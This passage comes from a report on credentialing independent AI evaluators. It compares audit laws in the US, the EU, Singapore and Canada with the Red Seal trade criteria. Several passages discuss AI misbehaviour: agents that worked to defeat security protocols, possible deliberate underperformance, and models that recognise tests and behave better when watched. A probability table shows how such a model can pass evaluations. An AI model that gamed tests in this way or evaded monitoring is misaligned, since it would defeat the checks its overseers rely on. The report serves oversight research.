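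SB 813 as enacted has no state commission to oversee AI standards, though some summaries describe one from an earlier version of the bill. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, that version would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI, with minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The commission would also have set the criteria for promoting qualified auditors to IVOs.

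Registration with an optional designation above it looks a little like a provincial certificate with a Red Seal, but nobody checks competence at registration. The designation also belongs to the nonprofit, so an evaluator who leaves can't take it to a job elsewhere, whereas a welder keeps the Red Seal after changing employers.

### How California's rules may change in 2027

Both laws may change before they have much effect. On 18 September, nine days after signing them, Newsom issued an order on AI safety, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), the order directs the Government Operations Agency to implement both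 laws faster. The agency can open the register and publish its IVO criteria early, because the statutes set only deadlines for those steps, but the legislature fixed the starting date of the ban on unregistered audits, so an executive order presumably cannot move it.

The order also convened experts to consider stronger rules, including one that would place a designated IVO inside each frontier company for regular audits and evaluations. They published their recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. If the legislature agreed, developers would have to use outside evaluators, and the law would clearly cover model testing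 as well as audits of company practice.

These proposals have a good chance of becoming bills. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) quotes governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who intends to put independent verification into law and says the work begins in January. In early December, KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* reported that Newsom planned one more executive order, on newly drafted safety bills, so that state agencies could start preparing before the bills pass.

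Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report's section on IVOs but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays them. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, agreed with the report that IVOs should first monitor steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. IVOs would then have to watch how a company uses AI in its research, perhaps by working on site. This has little in common with the Zero Energy test, so a credential designed around hacking tests could fail to cover the work California wants most.

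The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), it argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could fragment regulation. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Fragmentation would also affect evaluators, since a small testing firm that has to learn different criteria for California and the European Union will spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on testing. SB 813's instruction to align with existing standards answers part of the objection, but only once adequate standards exist.

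### Other states and Congress

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on several of the bills. The act also has rules on access and on keeping and publishing the results. The article mentions no register of auditors and no exam. California, by contrast, will keep a list of auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

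Virginia's HB 797 only requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. That bill could matter more to a credential than anything California has passed, because a new licensing law could include an exam. But if Virginia wants to attract testing firms to the Washington suburbs, it has a reason to keep the requirements light.

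In California, an auditor can do the same work as an IVO without the designation, so the coalition is wrong, in the vocabulary of trade certification, to call the state's arrangements a licensing process. The register law bans unregistered people only from auditing controls needed for compliance with state law, but the coalition describes it as a ban on their conducting AI audits.

More states may follow. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

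Congress has not passed a comparable law. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) called one proposal, the FRONTIER Act, a meaningful step forward, but objected that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Such records matter to evaluators because even an excellent auditor who arrives a year after a model's release can check only what the company wrote down.

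### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with several of the largest AI companies. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. It also calls for internal teams to address the risks they identify and for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the response.

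Desai objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to conduct these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of experienced attackers a month with the model, while the other might hire a firm that helped design the controls and ask it to review a narrow part of them. She wants the signatories to agree on minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review.

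Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business. Her description of the gap is still persuasive, and neither the White House nor the companies seem to have replied to it publicly. One possible defence of the gap is that the people who know most about dangerous capabilities often work at young nonprofits with no accreditation, and a strict definition in 2026 might have shut them out in favour of established assurance firms. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals both have necessary skills, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of a system.

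Competence is also hard to define. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The accord's failure to define independence is a weakness, because it could have done so without solving that problem.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but the Act does not require them to use an outside evaluator. The evaluation duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act allows the European Commission to enforce them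 from 2 August 2026.

That commitment is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those who don't must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test their models, in addition to their own staff. To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk in question, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. The evaluator must also agree to protect confidential business information.

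For evaluation teams, the code goes further than any other regime here and gives examples of relevant backgrounds:

- research or engineering experience, such as a doctorate, recognised publications or the professional equivalent;
- having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used method for evaluating the risk;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or in one with transferable knowledge if the field is new.

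These qualifications are alternatives, so someone without a degree can qualify through work, much as a challenger in a Canadian trade can. They are only indications of competence, and nobody examines evaluators or issues them a certificate. The developer decides whether an evaluator is good enough, and the Commission's AI Office can question that decision later. The next developer has to assess the same evaluator again, which a portable certificate would avoid.

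The code lets a developer do without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer has looked early enough, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody adequately qualified. This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer who would rather not find one could abuse it. A public list of people with a recognised credential would make it harder to claim that nobody qualified could be found.

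Under the Act's formal system for authorising assessors, national authorities designate organisations called "notified bodies" to check certain high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric ones, before they go on sale. Notified bodies have no role in evaluating general-purpose models.

The Commission can also evaluate a frontier model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the scientific panel that the Act set up to advise on these models. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. Panel members need up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI and must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Panel membership is the closest thing in any of these regimes to a personal certificate, because a public authority has judged named individuals competent.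 However, it is an appointment to a job and would not entitle a member to test models for anyone else, and 60 places are too few to form the basis of a profession.

### Singapore's accreditation programme

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme will accredit testing firms. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it on 18 May 2026, with a launch planned by the end of September. According to an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026), the nonprofit AI Verify Foundation runs the programme. The foundation is a subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

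The foundation's reason for the programme could also justify a Red Seal. Businesses want outside testers but struggle to identify capable ones because there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm. The problem is worst in technical testing, where expertise is scarce.

GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the foundation will keep a list of accredited firms, recognise their ability to test for AI risks and help them meet customers. The foundation promises a "meaningful and practical bar" for accreditation. The scheme's value to a firm is commercial, and the announcement did not require anyone to use an accredited firm.

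The programme grew out of the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. It covers products in use, in fields such as healthcare, finance, hiring and public services. A firm that can find flaws in a hospital's chatbot may not know how to tell whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. Accreditation in Singapore would therefore be weak evidence of competence to evaluate frontier models, at least until the foundation adds a category for them.

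### Canada

Canada does not seem to have a system for authorising AI evaluators. Neither the federal government nor any province appears to require evaluators to register or frontier developers to use an outside evaluator. The federal AI safety institute does not license anyone. The UK is similar, though it plans to build a profession of evaluators.

Canada came fairly close to setting qualifications for AI auditors. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have let a minister order a company to undergo an audit by someone with qualifications set in government regulations. The bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, and the government never wrote the regulations.

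The nearest existing rule is the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which concerns the federal government's own software. It requires departments to get peer review of systems that could seriously affect people, such as one that helps decide benefit claims. Suitable reviewers include qualified academics, researchers at nonprofits and contractors with a relevant specialty. The directive does not require reviewers to hold any particular certificate, and it does not apply to a private company that trains a frontier model.

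A province that created a voluntary certificate for evaluators could examine the first few dozen candidates itself, but probably no province has enough evaluators to justify the effort.

### The regimes compared

The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act, which is still a proposal.

| Regime | Whom it authorises | Competence required | Required or optional | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Auditors, mostly firms, though individuals can register | Team must collectively have the skills; no exam | Registration compulsory for covered AI audits | Ban starts 1 January 2029 |
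| California SB 813 | IVOs, mostly organisations | "Sufficient technical expertise", which the agency has yet to define | Optional | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No known register | No known exam | Annual audit compulsory for frontier developers | Enacted 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Under study | – | Bill possible in early 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody | Undefined | Voluntary commitment by companies | 29 September 2026 |
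| EU code of practice | Nobody; the developer chooses | Expertise in the risk, evaluation experience, security | Signatories commit to external evaluation, with exceptions | July 2025 |
| EU scientific panel | Named individuals | Current AI expertise, independence from providers | Commission may use them | Members appointed June 2026 |
| Singapore AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Testing firms | Technical testing ability | Optional | Launch planned by end of September 2026 |
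| Canada | Nobody | None | – | – |

### One evaluator with three clients

Suppose an evaluator in Montreal works for a ten-person testing firm and specialises in testing how well AI models can hack. Three clients want her to work on the same frontier model. The model's developer, in San Francisco, wants to know whether the company has complied with its own safety framework. The developer's Dublin office needs an external evaluation under the EU code. A bank in Singapore has built a customer service agent on the model and wants her to attack the agent before launch.

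Today she could accept all three jobs without applying to any government. Suppose the offers arrive in January 2029 instead, and the rules have not changed.

For the San Francisco job, her employer has to register in California, pay the fee and file its operating procedure. Being Canadian does not seem to be an obstacle, because the law requires no local office or residence. The state will require nothing from her personally. But if she left the developer eight months ago, and her job there had a material part in what the audit covers, her firm cannot assign her to the audit. She also cannot discuss a job with the developer during the audit. Because people in this field often move between labs and testing firms, these rules could exclude some of the best candidates.

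The Dublin job involves no application. The developer reviews the evaluator's publications, her past evaluations and her firm's security to decide whether she is adequately qualified. A respected credential would help her most here, because the code calls for expertise but doesn't specify how she must prove it.

The two jobs can also conflict, because California bars a registered auditor from evaluating an assessment that it materially designed or carried out for the same client. If her firm designs the hacking tests for Dublin, and the San Francisco audit has to judge whether the developer's hacking tests were adequate, the firm would be evaluating its own work. A credential certifying her skill could not remove this conflict, so the firm would have to turn down one of the jobs or persuade the developer to take that question out of the audit.

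The bank can hire any evaluator it likes. It may prefer a firm on Singapore's accredited list, in which case the evaluator's employer applies for a place on the list and she supplies a CV. The test is also different, because the bank cares less about whether the model can take over a network than about whether a customer can persuade the agent to reveal someone else's account balance.

Suppose she resigns and sets up alone. In California she would have to register her own business before conducting another covered audit, and show that she alone has all the skills the audit needs. In Singapore she would no longer be covered by her old firm's accreditation, and the programme might not suit one-person firms. In Dublin her expertise would count for as much as before, but she would have to replace the firm's security arrangements.

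If the Commission then asked her to evaluate the model on its behalf, her recent paid work for a provider would be a problem, because the Commission's experts must be independent of every provider.

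## AI evaluation measured against the Red Seal's entry criteria

The CCDA would not accept AI evaluation as a Red Seal trade today. No province certifies AI evaluators, there are probably too few of them to sustain an exam, and it is debatable whether they all do the same job.

The CCDA's tests for a new trade appear in the Red Seal Program's *Designating a New Red Seal Trade*.

| Criterion | What it guards against | AI evaluation in December 2026 |
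|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship and certification in at least five provinces or territories | A national seal that few governments use or help to run | Fails |
| National demand for the endorsement | A credential that employers ignore | Strong demand for evaluators, weak demand for a credential |
| Common scope of practice | One exam for people who do different jobs | Probably passes for model testing, fails if audit is included |
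| Industry support in each participating jurisdiction | A standard that nobody updates | No known commitments |
| At least 500 registered apprentices and 300 exam challengers | An exam with too few users to justify its upkeep | Fails |

The second column is mostly inference, because the council gives a reason only for the activity test. The Red Seal Program's *Process for Designating a New Red Seal Trade* says that enough activity supports the work of developing and maintaining standards and exams.

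A trade can apply only through a province or territory that its employers and workers have persuaded to sponsor it. The sponsor proposes a scope of practice that the other supporting governments broadly accept. Every apprenticeship authority then consults its own industry, the CCDA surveys employers and workers across the country, and its members decide by consensus. Work on the shared standard and exam starts only after they agree. The backers of an evaluator credential would have to write the exam first and seek government support afterwards.

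"Challengers" here almost certainly means everyone who writes the exam, including apprentices. The matching rule for keeping the seal, according to Skilled Trades Ontario, requires 500 apprentices for five consecutive years and 300 exams a year over five years. The exam figure is harder to reach. In a four-year programme, 300 finishers a year would require 1,200 apprentices even if nobody dropped out, and many do. COCA's *Mega-spending on training alone won’t solve Canada’s construction labour deficit* quotes an estimate that only 30 to 45 per cent of construction apprentices reach the Red Seal. Retakes and exams written by experienced workers have to make up the difference.

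The council applies its thresholds leniently. According to the Canadian Council of Directors of Apprenticeship's *2020 Annual Review* (2021), provinces and territories issued 15,761 endorsements that year, and ten trades accounted for 11,293 of them. The other forty-odd trades averaged about 100 each. The pandemic had cut certifications roughly in half, but even at twice that average, many trades would fall short of 300 exams. Falling below the thresholds therefore seems to prompt a review, and a trade can stay below them for years without losing the seal.

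### Demand for evaluators and demand for a credential

Legislators are creating work for evaluators faster than anyone is training people to do it. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that a Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Supporters of such laws worry that too few people have the skills to do this work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

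The CCDA asks specifically whether employers want the endorsement. METR judges candidates mainly through work tests and usually an in-person trial, according to its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Employers that assess candidates this way have little use for a certificate.

A state agency or a hospital that buys an evaluation can't run a trial like that, so demand for a credential is more likely to come from buyers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) expects these organizations to work first with frontier developers and later with ordinary businesses that use AI. It proposes a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential, modelled on the International Association of Privacy Professionals' certificate in AI governance, and says an accrediting body should oversee whoever issues it. The criteria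 for the credential and the institutions to issue and oversee it don't exist yet.

Industry support would be harder to secure, because in the Red Seal it means giving up experts' time. In 2020, despite the pandemic, tradespeople helped the council complete six standards, run four exam workshops and release 14 new exams. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, so if five attended a workshop, a fifth of them would stop testing models during it. No large employer of evaluators seems to have offered its staff's time. The industry would also include AI developers, which employ many evaluators and make the products that certified evaluators would judge.

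### Whether evaluation is one occupation

A Red Seal trade must have a significant number of common tasks in each province, though its name can vary. People who test models for cyber, biological and alignment risks also have many tasks in common. They choose a task that represents a danger, get the model to perform as well as it can, check the set-up for faults, read the transcripts and decide what the result means. *Apollo Research AI Safety Evals is hiring across Evals* advertises for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major labs. Most of that job would be familiar to someone who builds cyber ranges for the AI Security Institute.

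The subject knowledge overlaps much less. A tester needs laboratory experience to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and a good programmer can't pick that up in a month. On many teams a biologist grades the answers while an engineer runs the test, and it isn't obvious which of them should be certified as the evaluator. Cyber work also divides into specialties. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a blog post highly critical of METR's ties to OpenAI, notes that METR has advertised for a specialist in cyberforensics, the reconstruction of break-ins from digital traces, at $402,048 to $578,583 a year.

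Organisational audit differs from the other kinds of evaluation work because an auditor may never run a model. METR itself once distinguished audit from evaluation. In a statement from the GPT-4 era, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that its priority was the science of evaluations and that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. METR now investigates incidents too, and Irwin notes that six of its staff are to get employee-like access to an AI developer. The same organisation therefore increasingly does both evaluation and audit, though this doesn't show that the same person can do both.

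Canada divides some occupations into several trades, which can leave each trade with fewer apprentices. Ironworkers have a generalist trade and two specialist ones, for reinforcing and for structural or ornamental work. The three heavy equipment operator trades now under review cover the dozer, the excavator and the tractor loader backhoe. A single operator trade might have had enough apprentices to avoid the review.

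Model testing is probably one occupation with several specialisms, and auditing is probably a separate but related one. The evidence for this is thin because it is mostly job advertisements. A survey of what evaluators do in an ordinary week would be much better evidence, and the Red Seal's own standards began in roughly that way.

### How many evaluators there are

METR had 35 people in August 2026, including managers and operations staff. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, though some of them do research other than testing. Apollo Research probably has a few dozen people, some of them in monitoring or governance. The American and Canadian government institutes and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining models, do not seem to publish current headcounts. Each is probably smaller than the UK institute. AVERI was raising $13 million to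 cover 14 staff for two years, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

Including private security firms, perhaps 200 to 500 people worldwide have a main job at an outside organisation testing frontier models or auditing their developers. This rough guess is based on one firm and recent headcount, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Including developers' own testers might double the total. People who attack chatbots for business clients would number in the thousands, but most of them have never tested for the dangers that concern governments.

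Fellows on short research programmes are the closest equivalent to apprentices. MATS, one of the largest programmes, took about 100 people in its summer 2025 cohort. If all such programmes train a few hundred people a year and a third of them work on evaluations, the field gains roughly 100 trainees annually. They typically stay for about three months, so the number in training on any given day would be well below 100, compared with the CCDA's criterion of 500. The fellows also have no registered employer or agreed curriculum.

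AI evaluation is further from the exam threshold than it appears, because existing evaluators would sit the exam only once. If the field had 400 people and half of them wanted the credential, the first sitting would attract 200. If the field then grew by 50 per cent in a year, the second sitting would attract 100, half of the 200 newcomers.

### What a small exam costs

An exam needs new questions, secure delivery, marking and appeals whether 50 people write it or 3,000. The Red Seal's cost per trade does not seem to be public, so the figures below assume $600,000 a year for each exam. That is not a large sum, since it would pay for little more than one person at AVERI's planned spending of about $460,000 per employee per year. The last column assumes four separate exams, with candidates spread evenly among them.

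| Candidates per year | Cost per candidate, one exam | Cost per candidate, four exams |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $12,000 | $48,000 |
| 300 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| 3,000 | $200 | $800 |

A $12,000 fee would be absurd for a tilesetter. It would be more reasonable for METR, which has advertised a research job at $250,000 to $450,000, because the fee would be about 3 to 5 per cent of the salary. Freelancers, academics and evaluators in poorer countries would find it much harder to pay, and a credential that only rich employers could afford would not widen the pool of evaluators. With four exams, the fee would be unaffordable for nearly everyone until the field was many times larger.

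If 15 experts write the questions, they can't sit the exam because they have seen the answers, and this is a bigger problem than the cost. It hardly matters in a trade with thousands of members, but with 50 candidates a year, the people left out would include many of those whose reputations would give the credential its standing.

### The trade that lost its seal

Electric motor systems technicians test, rebuild and repair motors, generators and transformers. In 2017 the CCDA put the trade under review because few people used its Red Seal standard and exam. Use stayed low, and on 20 November 2019 the council's members agreed to remove the trade from the Red Seal programme, according to SkilledTradesBC's *Winder Electrician Transition Plan* (2021). Because of COVID-19, they postponed the final date to 31 July 2022 so that apprentices already in the programme could finish.

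The provinces reacted differently. British Columbia kept the certificate, with the same 6,000 hours of work and technical training, but replaced the Red Seal exam with a provincial one. Ontario still examines and certifies people in the trade, according to Skilled Trades Ontario's *Electric Motor System Technician*. The Government of Manitoba's *Electric Motor System Technician* says that training and certification are no longer available because the trade has lost its seal.

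Manitoba's reaction is the more worrying one for evaluators. Where a government keeps its own certificate, a worwho can no longer get the seal can still qualify. An international credential for evaluators would have no such certificate to fall back on at first, so if its sponsors abandoned the exam, newcomers would have no credential to earn.

A newly published standard doesn't protect a trade from review either. The Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Occupational Standards Updates* listed tilesetter among the trades with new standards, and the trade is now under review. Removal has also become more expensive for apprentices, because Employment and Social Development Canada's *Team Canada Strong* (2026) offers $5,000 to those who certify in a Red Seal trade, and apprentices in a delisted trade presumably can't claim it.

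### Whether a growing field should wait

Supporters of an early credential can reply that the CCDA's thresholds suit trades that already have many workers, while AI evaluation has to grow quickly or the new audit laws will not work. A credential could show newcomers what to learn and give governments a reason to trust unfamiliar evaluators. Delay can also make standards harder to align. Canada's provinces let their apprenticeship programmes drift apart for decades and then had to reconcile them trade by trade. By the end of 2020 they had reached agreements on 40 trades and were still implementing many of them.

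Whether the exam can attract enough candidates depends on how fast the field grows. If half of all newcomers sit the exam, 300 candidates a year requires 600 newcomers a year. Starting from 400 evaluators, a field growing by 50 per cent a year would reach that level in about three years, and a founder could reasonably subsidise the exam until then. At 20 per cent a year it would take about eleven years, which is longer than most funders will wait. The growth rate depends heavily on whether legislatures make outside evaluation compulsory, as Massachusetts is considering.

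Headcount may also grow more slowly than the work, because AI models now do some of it. Ottenheimer complains that METR used about $400,000 in donated credits for an OpenAI model to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents. The complaint is about independence, but the case also shows that a small team can use a model to do a lot of reading.

The reply also depends on a credential bringing in more evaluators, which is doubtful at the top of the field. If METR cannot fill jobs paying half a million dollars, the likely reason is that few people can do them, and an exam would not produce more. It might make the shortage worse by taking senior people away from testing and from supervising juniors. A credential is more likely to add evaluators for routine work, such as running established tests or checking a company's records. Plenty of security engineers and auditors could probably learn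 to do this work, and they currently have no agreed way to show that they have.

Representative Sara Jacobs told *Transformer*, which published Irwin's article, that a bill she is drafting with Don Beyer would have the government do some of the verification until enough private organisations can. This is another way to cover the gap, though it would not certify any evaluators.

There is a strong case for writing a shared description of the work early, because a few dozen people could do it and it would stop each government from inventing its own. The case for an early exam is much weaker. The sponsors could follow the CCDA's practice of letting a trade stay below the threshold for several years before reviewing it, and announce in advance how many candidates they need and by what date.

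## Writing a competency standard while methods are disputed

The Red Seal Program has a method that a few dozen evaluators could use to write a shared description of their work. The method relies on experienced workers mostly agreeing on what good work looks like. AI safety evaluators agree about statistics, experiment design and reporting, but they disagree about how hard to try to get a model to do something before concluding that it can't, what to conclude when a model appears to detect that it is being tested, and what evidence would show that a model's risk is low.

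### How tradespeople write a standard

Each apprenticeship authority in Canada nominates people who work in the trade, and unions and employers' associations can nominate others. The nominees meet at a national workshop and draft the standard over several sessions by describing what they do and what they need to know. People across the trade can then comment in a two-month online survey. After that, the authorities convene committees of experts to review the comments and the whole draft. According to the Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Occupational Standards Development Process*, practitioners supply all the content, and the programme's staff organise it and run the consultations.

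Each participating province or territory also asks its industry whether workers there perform each activity and, if so, what percentage of the certification should depend on it. The national averages guide the exam plan. The Red Seal Program's *About the Red Seal Occupational Standard (RSOS)* defines a sub-task as part of the "common core" if workers perform it in at least 70 per cent of the jurisdictions that respond, which means ten if all 13 respond.

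A trade can therefore include work that its national exam does not test. *Pie Chart of Red Seal Examination Weightings* (2016) assigns 24 per cent of the plumbing exam to drains and sewers and the rest to six other activities. The exam leaves out an eighth activity, fire protection systems, because it is not common core. Plumbers install sprinklers in some provinces, but a Red Seal is not evidence that its holder can do that work.

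### The construction craft worker's standard

Construction craft workers prepare building sites, put up scaffolding and place concrete. The *Red Seal Occupational Standard* for the trade divides their work into major work activities, each activity into tasks, and each task into sub-tasks. Under each sub-task, it lists skills, with performance criteria that describe what a worker does while performing the sub-task.

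The construction craft worker trade has seven major work activities. The Red Seal Program's *Examination Weightings* gives site work the largest share of the exam, at 20 per cent, followed by concrete work at 19, common occupational skills at 18, masonry at 12, utility and pipeline work at 11, and scaffolding and roadwork at 10 each. The exam has 100 questions, so each percentage point is one question. SkilledTradesBC's *Construction Craft Worker Inter-provincial examinations* breaks the shares down by task, such as four questions on basic demolition and three on safety watches.

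The exam has no questions on two of the standard's tasks: continuous learning, and communication and mentoring. The programme presumably considers them part of the job but doubts that a written exam can tell a good mentor from a bad one. An evaluators' standard would have the same problem with more of its content, because much of what evaluators agree on concerns conduct.

The standard dates from 2025 and replaced one from 2015. The older exam plan from SkilledTradesBC had 18 questions on concrete, 19 on site work and 9 on scaffolding, and each of those activities has since gained one question. Demolition went from two questions to four. On 13 July 2026, British Columbia switched to exams that match the new standard, according to SkilledTradesBC's *Official Program Standards Notice* (2026). Electricians also have a new standard, but its exams are still under development, according to the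 Red Seal Program's *Construction Electrician* page.

A ten-year-old standard does little harm in concrete work, because concrete still sets in much the same way, but an AI evaluation standard from 2015 would predate every model that evaluators test today.

### What evaluators agree on

Evaluators have borrowed most of the principles they agree on from older sciences, such as psychology and clinical research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal by 48 authors from testing organisations, universities and think tanks, calls for evaluators to choose their questions, measures and success criteria before they see the results. It also calls for tests that measure what they are meant to measure and resemble the conditions in which people will use the model, and for records good enough for another auditor to repeat the work.

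Agreement on reporting has already produced a standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. It covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access, restrictions on publication and conflicts of interest. The standard governs how organisations work and report, and no one has to pass an assessment to follow it.

Statistics can settle some arguments. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a hacking task. If the attempts were independent, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its true success rate in that set-up could still be as high as 26 per cent. Any competent evaluator would agree that it is wrong to report that the model "cannot" do the task.

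Even when evaluators follow the same rules, their choices can change the results substantially. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which expresses the difficulty of the tasks it can complete by how long they take a human. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times, which measure the pace of improvement, changed by less than 10 per cent. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test one remaining source of bias, which suggests that more evidence could resolve the disagreement.

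Transformer's *Against the METR graph* raises a harder objection to the same measure. About a third of the tasks in the collection from which METR drew its benchmark have public solutions, so models have almost certainly seen some of the answers in training. Everyone agrees that leaked answers can inflate a score, but there is no agreed way to correct the score afterwards.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

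A model's score depends on how the evaluator sets it up, including what tools and instructions it gets, how many attempts it has, how long it may work, and whether it receives extra training for the task. Evaluators call this elicitation. Brundage and colleagues say that elicitation should be sufficient to reveal the model's true capabilities. Almost all evaluators would probably agree, but they dispute how much elicitation is sufficient.

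One evaluator might stop when extra effort no longer raises the score. Another might continue until she has matched what a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could spend. A third might insist on retraining the model first, in case it is deliberately underperforming. All three choices are defensible, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The AI Security Institute had no statistical rule for when to stop trying to get GPT-5.6 Sol through the Zero Energy test.

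Tests also become less useful as models improve. The August blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to separate them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. When tests saturate, evaluators have to rely on weaker evidence, such as staff surveys or the company's own rate of progress, and they have no settled rules for weighing it.

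### When a model may know it is in a test

In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. They kept the tasks the same and varied the identity they presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer with apparent employees of AI labs. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do so visibly. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said of the problem: "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

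Suppose a misaligned model behaves well whenever it detects a test, but misbehaves in half the situations it classifies as real. An evaluator runs 20 independent scenarios and sees no misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that this bad model passes all 20 |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Half | About 1 in 300 |
| 90 per cent | About 1 in 3 |

A clean record almost rules out this kind of misalignment if the model recognises no tests, but it is very weak evidence if the model recognises nine in ten. Two evaluators can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about the model, because neither knows what share of the tests it recognises.

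They also disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is not convinced by sampling ordinary interactions, because it does not let evaluators anticipate problems. Records of real use avoid the artificiality of a test, but they contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that evaluators worry about most.

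Examiners could fairly ask candidates to explain why a clean record might mislead, but it would be unfair to accept only Chiodo's answer about what to do next.

### Two readings of a low risk

METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 shows how far two experienced organisations can differ even when they reach the same conclusion.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its argument is a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model did misbehave. The company concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in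 its previous report. It also listed weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

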